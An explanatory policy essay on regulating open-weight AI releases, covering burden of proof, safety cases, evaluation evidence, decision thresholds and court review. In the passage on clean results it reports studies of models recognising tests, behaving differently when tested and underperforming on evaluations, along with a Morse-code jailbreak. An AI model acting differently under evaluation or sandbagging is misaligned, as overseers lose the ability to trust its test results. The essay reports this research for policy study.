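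A shifting burden of proof suits a hold on an open-weight release. The adverse finding serves as the first showing, and the developer must then rebut it or offer a mitigation. This also gives the evaluator a reason to write a careful report, because a poorly supported one won't shift the burden.

However, the shift has to happen before publication. According to the FDA's *Withdrawal of Enrofloxacin for Poultry*, the withdrawal took effect on 12 September 2005, almost five years after the centre proposed it. Bayer kept its approval in the meantime. That delay was bad for an antibiotic, but at least farmers could no longer buy the drug for poultry once the approval ended.

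Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), once the EPA has cancelled or suspended a pesticide, anyone who wants it allowed again must show that substantial new evidence exists and requires a different decision. This rule keeps the decision from lapsing by accident, as a FRONTIER Act order could. But it also keeps a wrong decision in force if no new evidence appears. Regular review with the burden on the government seems better for AI, because evaluations quickly go out of date.

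### The safety case

A developer that bears the burden of proof needs a way to argue that a release is safe enough. Engineers in several industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

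In the invented case, the main claim might be that publishing the weights will not materially help a novice build a biological weapon. The developer could divide this into three smaller claims: the model gives little help as released, it still gives little help after a skilled attacker has spent $1 million retraining it, and connecting it to scientific databases does not change the result. For each, the developer would provide evidence and explain why it supports the claim. An official who disagrees can then point to the step they dispute.

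*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Only the first works well for published weights. Users can remove the controls and train away trustworthy behaviour, and an AI adviser would have the same difficulty vouching for every altered copy.

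The choice of argument also limits how reassuring existing cases should be. In the survey of expert opinion *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, Joshua Clymer says companies could already give high assurance against chemical and biological misuse. Clymer's example is Anthropic, whose safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attacks by skilled contractors. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot use that argument.

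Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, support safety cases but think AI researchers have copied the method badly. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the AI work starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker, by contrast, argues from its design decisions as well as its successful test flights. They also warn of "paper safety", where a company writes the safety case to confirm a decision it has already made.

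This criticism is especially relevant to open weights, because a developer that starts its safety case 30 days before release is too late to filter the training data. It also cannot maintain the case in the usual way after release, because it cannot retire the released copies.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom the survey also quotes, objects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe may make them worse at noticing that it isn't. Greenblatt also worries about tests that could support a safety case but would not change anyone's actions if they indicated danger. The second worry applies mainly to advisory designs. A rule that stops the release after a bad result largely addresses this worry, but also gives the developer a stronger reason to choose easy tests.

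Fixed rules are a simpler alternative to safety cases. The survey summarises an argument by Buhl and colleagues that rules are easier to enforce, more transparent and cheaper to follow, while safety cases adapt better to new technology and leave responsibility with the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours making developers demonstrate safety, but says governments would need enough expertise to check the claims. That condition is hard to meet within 30 days. A sensible compromise is to require a safety case only after an adverse finding, make the developer include its unfavourable tests, and pay an independent team to look for flaws in the argument.

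### What adverse and clean results prove

If a model writes a working attack on well-protected software during a test, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, because it is unlikely to succeed by luck. Adverse results can still mislead, because the model may have seen the answers in training, the task may be easier than the real one, or a grader may mistake a confident but wrong laboratory protocol for a useful one.

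A clean result is weaker evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a harmful capability. Its example is a model that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after release.

One reason is poor elicitation, which means the testers did not get the model's best work. A model may fail when it gets one attempt and no tools, then succeed with a web browser and several tries. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which the elicitation method changed results on some agentic tasks much more than the model version did. An evaluator with a week and a basic set-up may therefore miss an ability that users discover later.

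Models may also recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer did best in its family. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

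Li and colleagues did not measure whether a model that correctly identifies a test when asked would also notice one unprompted, or whether it would act on noticing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of six models and found that all six represented test prompts and real-use prompts differently. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

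Other evidence is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when tested, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. An evaluator needs the model's weights to use this method, but a developer that plans to publish them in 30 days has little reason to refuse access.

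*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that doubt about a clean test result does not prove that the model is hiding something. A law that treated every way a test could miss a problem as evidence of danger would make testing pointless, because no result could help the developer.

For open-weight models, the evaluator also has to anticipate later fine-tuning. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, ordinary tests can show only a lower bound on what a model might do in the worst case, while simulated tampering gives a better idea of the upper bound. The simulated attacker should be capable, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for people with no technical skill to download. The framework therefore recommends setting the threshold for a dangerous capability lower for open-weight models than for hosted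 ones.

Fine-tuning also affects which measurements matter. *FUSE* (2026) separates what a model knows, how well it resists harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are when it does respond. It warns that measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts and refuse to share them. That is a good reason for caution about a hosted model's test scores, but it is much less relevant to published weights, since users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

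### From a capability to a probability of harm

Even a perfect capability test would not show how likely an attack is, because someone must also want to use the model for harm, obtain materials, do the practical work and avoid being caught. Two studies of models from 2025 show how much the practical work matters.

Zhang and colleagues ran a computer-based trial with 57 novices. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

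Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks represented the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

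Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

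So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that the models helped at all.

Lawyers on either side could use this trial. If the statute requires proof that the model gives novices some help, 85.5 per cent comfortably exceeds "more likely than not". The government would probably lose if it had to prove that the model gives them substantial help in completing the work. The definition of the danger can matter as much as the standard of proof, and "materially helps" could be read either way.

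The trial supports scepticism about benchmark scores, but it provides little evidence about the models of December 2026, which are far more capable. It also tested novices, and people with laboratory training might gain more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make weapons. They treated unresolved doubt as a reason for precaution, as it is in drug law.

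### A hypothetical example in numbers

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 10 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous enough that nobody should publish their weights. A test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 harmless.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
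|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One adverse result | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two independent adverse results | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| One adverse result, then a clean one | 16 | 81 | 16% |
| One clean result | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

The test flags most dangerous models, but a model it flags is still slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If only 1 per cent of models were dangerous, a flagged model would have just a 7.5 per cent chance of being dangerous.

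"Reasonable grounds" has no fixed percentage, but it generally doesn't require an even chance, so the 47 per cent chance after one adverse result should be enough. That figure falls just short of "more likely than not". Two independent adverse results raise the chance to 88 per cent, which meets that standard and probably also "clear and convincing", a standard lawyers sometimes place at around 75 per cent. The 2.4 per cent chance after a clean result would not normally meet any of the three standards.

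Shifting the burden of proof from the government to the developer would not by itself change the outcome after one adverse result. With the probability of danger at 47 per cent, the government could not show that danger is more likely than not, while the developer could show that safety is, at 53 per cent. The developer would lose only if the law also set a higher standard, such as clear and convincing evidence of safety, or required tests good enough to settle the question. Drug law requires such tests. The enrofloxacin decision applied the ordinary "more likely than not" standard to individual facts, but Bayer had to show safety through adequate tests using all reasonably applicable methods.

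### How sure should an authority be?

The right level of certainty depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. C is the loss from holding a harmless model, including what its users lose, and L is the loss that the authority avoids by holding a dangerous one.

If the authority allows the release, the expected loss is p × L. If it holds the release, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Holding is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

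p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is $1 billion, which could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance that publishing a dangerous model leads to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. L thus includes the probability of an attack. A short hold that costs $20 million is justified when p exceeds 2 per cent, and a permanent bar that costs $500 million when p exceeds 33 per cent.

One adverse result raises the probability of danger to 47 per cent, which is above both thresholds. A law that requires danger to be "more likely than not" would still let the developer publish. With these costs, that standard is too strict for barring release and far too strict for a short hold.

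A short hold seems justified even after one clean result, because the remaining 2.4 per cent chance of danger is slightly above the 2 per cent threshold. When a mistake would do far more harm than a delay, it can be worth testing a model twice before publishing its weights. A second independent clean result would reduce the chance of danger to about 0.5 per cent, and the hold should then end.

A short delay needs less proof only if it can prevent harm after it ends. If the developer publishes the same weights on day 31, the delay avoids only the harm that would have happened in the first month. If that harm is $20 million, the threshold for a delay costing $20 million is 50 per cent. The 2 per cent figure depends on the authority using the time to find out whether the model is dangerous and still being able to stop the release.

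L is larger when a release cannot be reversed. Suppose a developer that hosts its model could prevent 90 per cent of the loss by switching the model off at the first sign of trouble. L would then be $100 million, and the threshold for the short hold would be 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for published weights. The same evidence could therefore justify delaying the release of the weights but not the launch of the hosted service.

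Freely available rival models lower L. If attackers could cause 95 per cent of the same harm with weights that are already online, L would fall to $50 million. The threshold would rise to 29 per cent for the short hold and 91 per cent for the bar, so even two adverse results would not justify a bar.

The formula also helps to explain why developers ignore advice. A company might lose $500 million by giving up its release but expect lawsuits to make it pay for only 5 per cent of any harm. For that company, L is $50 million. On financial grounds alone, it would go ahead with the release even if it thought the chance of danger was 88 per cent, though a sense of responsibility or fear for its reputation may still stop it.

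Legislators can also decide that some losses don't count. In the enrofloxacin case, the commissioner excluded evidence of the drug's economic benefits as irrelevant. This is like setting C close to zero, so that almost any serious doubt justifies withdrawal. The FRONTIER Act's private assessors would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. That seems fairer for open weights, which help researchers and people who defend computer systems, but it gives the developer more uncertain estimates to argue about.

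### Comparing the errors of the three designs

The same invented figures can illustrate how the designs go wrong. In this example, developers ignore every adverse finding under the advisory design. Under the delaying design, the authority holds each flagged model for a second independent test, bars it if that result is also adverse, and otherwise lets the developer publish it. Under the prohibitive design, one adverse result permanently bars the model. The assumed costs are $1 billion for each dangerous release, $500 million for each harmless model barred, and $20 million for each harmless model delayed and then released.

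| Design, for 1,000 models | Dangerous models released | Harmless models barred | Harmless models only delayed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 100 | 0 | 0 | $100 billion |
| Delaying, with a second test | 36 | 9 | 81 | $42 billion |
| Prohibitive, after one result | 20 | 90 | 0 | $65 billion |

The delaying design does best here because the second test clears most false alarms at low cost. But it releases 16 dangerous models that the second test wrongly clears and the prohibitive design would have stopped. A fixed waiting period followed by release regardless of the second test's result would cost almost $102 billion, slightly more than doing nothing, unless defenders used the time well.

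The cost of the advisory design depends on how many flagged releases developers cancel. It would fall to $82.5 billion if they cancelled half, and would equal the cost of the prohibitive design if they cancelled all of them.

The second test helps only if it is independent. If it uses the same questions and graders as the first, it may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the delaying design would bar the same models as the prohibitive one and cost $65 billion. A different kind of test run by a different evaluator, such as a laboratory trial after a set of written questions, is more useful than a repeat.

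The costs also depend on the quality of the tests and the share of models that are dangerous. If models recognised the first test and underperformed, so that it caught only 40 per cent of the dangerous ones, barring release after one adverse result would cost $105 billion, more than the advisory design, and most of the models barred would be harmless. If the original test were used but only 1 per cent of models were dangerous, the advisory and delaying designs would each cost about $10 billion and the prohibitive design more than $51 billion. These figures support reserving a bar for models that already have a serious finding from a good evaluator.

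L is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has good data on how often published weights will lead to catastrophe. With the other assumptions unchanged, the delaying design is cheapest if L is between about $96 million and $2.4 billion. L could fall below that range when equally capable weights are already public, and the advisory design then costs least. If L is above the range, the authority should bar a release after one adverse result, even though most of the models it stops will be harmless.

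## How can a decision be appealed and reviewed in court?

In the invented example of 1,000 models, a model with one adverse result was slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous, so developers need a way to get mistaken findings corrected. An appeal within the agency can re-examine the science in weeks. A court usually takes months, and it decides whether the agency acted lawfully, not whether it was right about virology.

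### Correcting a finding before anyone sues

The simplest remedy is to show the developer a draft. In the invented case, the evaluator might send its draft report to the developer on 22 February 2027, a week before the report goes to the authority. The developer may notice that the graders accepted laboratory protocols with a missing step, or that the evaluator tested an older version of the model. But a company with persistent lawyers could also pressure the evaluator to soften its wording. To guard against this, the authority can ask for the draft and the developer's comments along with the final report.

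A retest may settle a dispute about how the evaluator ran the test. If the dispute is about whether the test measures real danger, a second evaluator with a different method is more useful, provided the developer doesn't choose that evaluator.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission appoints the outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models. It must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts the expert has had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object in writing, and the Commission can then dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. A developer with only a reasonable suspicion is unlikely to meet that standard.

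Medicines agencies have more experience with appeals on scientific questions. According to the FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*, a company that cannot resolve a dispute with the division reviewing its drug can appeal to the next level of management, including over the reasons for a clinical hold. The agency replies within 30 days, though Pelham, in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance Clarifying Dispute Resolution Above Divisional Level*, describes this as a goal that the agency can extend when it asks for clarification. Officials may consult outside experts, and a company that is still dissatisfied can appeal to the commissioner's office. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, explains that the company can also ask for one of the FDA's scientific advisory committees to review the dispute.

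The appeal is limited to the evidence the division already had, and the division reviews any new data. An appeal therefore suits a developer who thinks officials misread the trial with novices, but not one who has since run a better trial. A clinical hold stays in force during the appeal, and the same rule is right for open weights.

After a negative opinion on a medicine from the European Medicines Agency, the company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days to submit its detailed grounds (European Medicines Agency). The agency's committee then has another 60 days to reconsider, with a different member leading the assessment. For veterinary medicines, the committee has 90 days, and the company can ask it to consult a scientific advisory group (European Medicines Agency). Re-examination sometimes changes the result. In July 2024 the committee rejected the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab,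 and in November it recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients with a lower risk of side effects.

Neither timetable fits easily into the 30 days of the invented case. If the developer appealed on 8 March under the FDA's rules, the reply would be due on 7 April, a week after the planned release. Under the European timetable, the answer could come as late as 29 June, although the developer could submit its grounds early to try to get a faster answer.

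The FDA's procedure is less independent than Europe's. Under *SOPP 8005*, everyone who may decide an appeal about biological products, from a deputy office director upwards, works in the centre that made the original decision. A hearing officer from outside the agency would be more independent but would know less about virology. For an AI finding, the authority could put the scientific questions to a panel of experts who took no part in the evaluation and leave the legal questions to an outside officer.

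In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets a person skip an agency's internal appeal and go straight to court unless a statute requires the appeal, or the agency's own rules both require it and suspend the decision in the meantime. An agency that made internal appeals compulsory by rule would therefore have to let the developer publish the weights while the appeal was pending. Congress can avoid this by requiring the appeal in the statute and keeping the order in force during the appeal.

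### When can a developer sue over advice?

The APA generally lets courts review only "final agency action", and a finding that the developer is free to ignore may not qualify.

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a dispute over water from the Klamath Project, a network of dams and canals in Oregon and California. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued a "biological opinion" advising the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project, that operating it was likely to jeopardise two endangered species of fish. The opinion proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs, and the Bureau agreed to comply. Ranchers and irrigation districts, who expected to get less water, sued the Service. The government replied that the opinion was only advice and that the Bureau made the final decision.

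The ranchers won the right to sue. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The opinion completed the Service's work and changed the Bureau's legal position, because the Bureau could harm the fish without penalty only if it followed the Service's conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted the opinion's "powerful coercive effect" on the Bureau, but it did so when deciding whether the Service had caused the ranchers' loss, which is a separate question from finality. Pressure from customers and insurers may likewise prove that an AI finding harmed the developer, but it probably does not make the finding final.

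*Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes*, a 2016 case about a peat mine, helps clarify when a finding can be challenged in court. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Corps issues two kinds of determination on whether land contains federally protected waters. A preliminary determination says that there "may" be such waters, while an approved one gives a definite answer and lasts five years. The mining companies could challenge an approved determination immediately, because a favourable one would have protected them from government enforcement. They did not first have to dig and risk prosecution, or apply for a permit, which took the average applicant 788 days and cost $271,596.

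On this test, a finding by the government's testers under the June 2026 executive order is almost certainly unreviewable, because it has no legal consequences. That would change if Congress barred federal agencies from buying any model with an adverse finding, or shielded developers from certain lawsuits only after a clean report. OpenAI's plan is a harder case because the duty to publish a response is a legal consequence, but a judge might think it too slight. The evaluator's wording would matter too, since "the model may help novices" resembles the preliminary determination and "the model exceeds the statutory threshold" resembles the approved one.

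Courts can sometimes review one agency's finding before another agency acts on it. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), a federal appeals court let pesticide makers challenge a biological opinion on their insecticides while EPA was still deciding what to do about the products. A developer might cite that case to challenge a CAISI finding before the commerce secretary issued an order. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the government could answer that the finding is only one step in a single department's decision.

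Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticises the requirement of legal consequences because it seems to keep non-binding agency rules out of court until the agency enforces them. Advisory AI findings create a similar unfairness, since a careless report could drive away a developer's customers without the evaluator having to defend it. But allowing a lawsuit over every report would lead evaluators to write more vaguely, and an advisory finding is only useful if it is clear.

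A developer cannot use the APA against a private evaluator, because the act covers only government agencies. The developer could sue for breach of contract if the evaluator ignored an agreed test procedure, or for defamation if the report contained a false statement of fact. A cautious judgement on mixed evidence would rarely support either claim. Once an agency bases an order on the private report, the developer can challenge the order and attack the report as part of the agency's evidence.

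A law that let a private evaluator's finding automatically bar release would be more vulnerable, because the developer could argue that Congress had unlawfully given government power to a private body. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected that argument in a case about a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept the power to make final decisions. An AI statute is safer if an official has to adopt the finding before it has legal force.

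### Suing over a hold that never ends

Under a hold, the developer may have no decision to challenge. The APA tells courts to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", and judges usually apply six factors from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC. Applied to a hold on open weights, they give the developer only modest help:

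| TRAC factor | Effect on a developer's case |
|---|---|
| The agency's timing must follow a "rule of reason" | An orderly queue may be enough to satisfy it |
| Congress may have set a timetable | The developer's best argument, if there is one |
| Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake | The government will reply that the hold protects health |
| Speeding up one case may harm other priorities | Weighs against the developer if evaluators are scarce |
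| The court considers the interests that delay harms | Lost sales and a shrinking lead over rivals count |
| The delay can be unreasonable without any bad faith | The developer need not prove a hidden motive |

The TRAC case shows how patient judges can be. The FCC had spent almost five years on one claim that AT&T had overcharged telephone customers and nearly two on another. The court did not decide whether those delays were unlawful, because the agency promised to hurry. Instead, the court told the FCC to provide target dates within 30 days and progress reports every 60 days. UK AISI estimates that open models are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so a model could lose most of its commercial value within a few such reporting periods.

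A challenge to agency delay is stronger when a statute sets a deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* finds that courts defer more to an agency's priorities when Congress has set no deadline. *Agency Delay* argues that even decades of inaction are not unreasonable if the agency lacks the resources to act. But a challenge can fail even when the agency has missed a deadline. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit agreed that the FDA had missed a 180-day limit on a generic-drug application from Barr Laboratories and still refused to intervene, because an order would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the same queue.

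The developer also has to identify a discrete action that the law required the agency to take. The U.S. Supreme Court set this limit in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A judge can therefore order an agency to answer an application but cannot usually dictate the answer. If a statute blocks the release of model weights "until the danger is mitigated" and sets no date for a decision, the developer may not be able to name any action that is overdue.

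An agency can also end a lawsuit over delay by making the decision. Baoming Chen had waited nearly two years for an immigration waiver when he sued in February 2023. A judge dismissed the case 15 months later. Chen appealed on a Friday in August 2024, and the agency approved his application the following Monday, so the appeals court declared the case moot. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Chen's lawyers, Tutt, Callahan and colleagues (2026), call the remedy for delay "largely a dead letter". They had reason to put it strongly because they were asking the Supreme Court to change the rules, but the dates in Chen's case support them.

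Such a suit may still be worth bringing, because if it leads the authority to refuse release, the developer gets a decision with reasons that it can challenge. A statute that treated silence after a deadline as a refusal would let the developer challenge that refusal without the first lawsuit.

### Asking a court to overturn an order

Courts readily hear challenges to a written order against publication, but they rarely reassess the science. Under the APA, the judge must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The judge normally reads only the file the agency had when it decided, and checks whether the agency considered the important evidence and gave reasons that fit it. The developer must therefore get its own experts' reports into the file before the agency decides.

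*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) is the classic example of an agency failing this test. Regulators had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. They never explained why they did not just require airbags. An AI authority would make a similar mistake if it banned publication of the full model without considering a smaller version that the developer had offered to publish instead.

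Judges give agencies much more room on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, also from 1983, the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, though nobody could be certain of that. The Court held that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". An agency's judgment about whether an AI model would help a novice build a biological weapon is this kind of prediction.

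Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency's reading. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for government-approved observers on their boats. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a technical term, and the judge then checks that the agency stayed within that grant.

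Suppose the authority bars publication in the invented case. Three of the developer's arguments would get quite different treatment:

| The developer's argument | How a judge would approach it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The novices' tasks were too easy to prove real danger | With deference, as a scientific judgement | The order stands if the authority gave a sensible answer |
| The authority ignored a second trial that found no effect | By checking whether the reasons deal with important evidence | The authority has to decide again |
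| The statute does not cover help that rival models already give | Independently, as a question of law | Either side could win |

The third argument is the most promising for open-weight developers. A court that accepted it could lift the order without deciding how dangerous the model is. Legislators who do not want judges to settle such points should define the terms in detail or clearly delegate the definition.

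Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the same standard can produce opposite results. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, banned all federal use of its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In September, the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain and upheld it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The cases covered different measures, so the rulings don't flatly contradict each other. But a developer would be unwise to assume that courts will always reject a thin explanation, particularly if the government invokes national security.

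Even a developer that wins in court may not be able to publish its model weights. The court usually sends the matter back to the agency, which can issue the same order again with better reasons. Judges sometimes leave a flawed order in force while the agency reconsiders, if the agency can probably fix it and lifting it would be disruptive. The government would have a strong argument for keeping the order in force in a case about publishing model weights.

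The court's role is very different if the government must ask it for the order, as Anthropic's draft bill would require. Suppose an official thinks it 60 per cent likely that the model would give novices material help, and a judge who reads the same evidence thinks it 40 per cent likely. A judge reviewing the official's order should uphold it if the official's view was reasonable. But if the government has to prove to the judge that danger is more likely than not, the judge should refuse the order. A judge deciding whether to issue an order can also hear the biologists give evidence and let the developer's lawyers question them, whereas in ordinary review both sides argue from the file.

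That makes some court-issued orders more accurate but slows nearly all of them. It also leaves the scientific question to a judge with no training in biology. A court-appointed expert would help, but finding one who is independent and qualified could take much of a 30-day waiting period.

### Secret evidence and decisions no court may review

American courts presume that people can challenge official actions that affect them. A passage in Open Casebook's *Access to Judicial Review* traces this presumption to an 1835 opinion, which held that it would "excite some surprise" if an official's mistake left a citizen with no appeal to the law. Congress can override the presumption, as it largely did for export controls.

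The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of government departments, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The president can block a purchase, and the foreign-investment statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings and actions.

Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, tested that bar. In 2012 it bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near a US Navy training area. CFIUS ordered it to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell them. Neither CFIUS nor the president showed Ralls the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the courts could not question the president's judgement about security but could enforce the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The government had to tell Ralls about the planned action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

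Nearly two years after the president's order, Ralls won a better procedure but not the right to build the wind farms. The case ended in a 2015 settlement that let Ralls transfer the projects to a buyer.

An AI developer could expect a similar result if it faced an unreviewable order. The right to unclassified evidence might help very little after a biological finding, because a government is most likely to classify the details that prove the danger. A developer told only that "expert testing indicates material uplift" cannot say what the experts got wrong. It would be better to let a few security-cleared outside scientists and lawyers review the full evidence on the developer's behalf, on the condition that they not share it with the company.

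The timing of the hearing is more flexible. The supply-chain statute in Anthropic's case lets officials postpone notice for urgent national security reasons. The D.C. Circuit found no breach of due process, because the department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then gave it a fair chance to respond. An emergency order against publishing weights might survive on the same basis. However, the government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company from publishing, and a publication ban also raises free-speech claims.

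### Can outsiders challenge a decision to allow release?

Suppose the authority clears the model on 20 March and a group of biologists thinks this is a serious mistake. To sue in federal court, they need standing, which means they must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the clearance is its cause, and that a ruling in their favour would probably remedy it.

Challengers must show a concrete injury, which is hard to do when the harm is a possible future catastrophe. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups challenged a rule that exempted American-backed projects abroad from a duty to consult about endangered species. They lost because members who had visited the animals' habitats had no definite plans to return. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by doctors to the FDA's looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, because the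 doctors did not prescribe it and could not show that the FDA's decision had injured them.

Courts have occasionally accepted a small probability of harm as grounds to sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group's expert calculated that two to four of its nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer as a result. The biologists in the invented case would struggle to produce a comparable figure for the risk from published weights.

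A business such as a DNA synthesis company might do better, because it could show that the release would force it to spend money on stricter screening. *Bennett* confirms that financial interests can count, but the judge might still decide that the company had chosen to spend the money.

The design of the law determines whether there is anything to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. So if an attorney general does not sue under a statutory ban, outsiders have little recourse unless the statute lets them sue the developer themselves.

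A waiting period that expires without a decision creates a similar gap. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split two to two over the results of an electricity auction in New England, so the prices took effect automatically. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2016 that there was no agency decision to review, and Congress later changed the energy statute to allow review after a deadlock. An AI law that permits release when the deadline passes should contain a similar clause if legislators want outsiders to have a remedy.

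A formal approval is easier to challenge because it is plainly an agency action. But the judges would defer to the authority's science as they did to the nuclear regulator's, and in that case deference favoured going ahead. The biologists would have 11 days to get the release stopped, and the judge could require them to post a bond to cover the developer's losses if they were wrong. After publication, winning could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

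### The European route

Article 94 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, gives developers the safeguards in Article 18 of an earlier regulation on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

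Article 5(3) of the Commission's July 2026 regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers, and a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the act. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

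This seems to give the Commission a way to hold back open weights, but a developer would have good arguments against it. A dangerous capability is not in itself an infringement, so the Commission would have to identify a duty that the developer had broken, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer could also argue that those duties do not yet bind a company that has put no model on the market. And because the regulation only implements the AI Act, a court might hold that it cannot create a power the Act does not contain. No court has ruled on these points.

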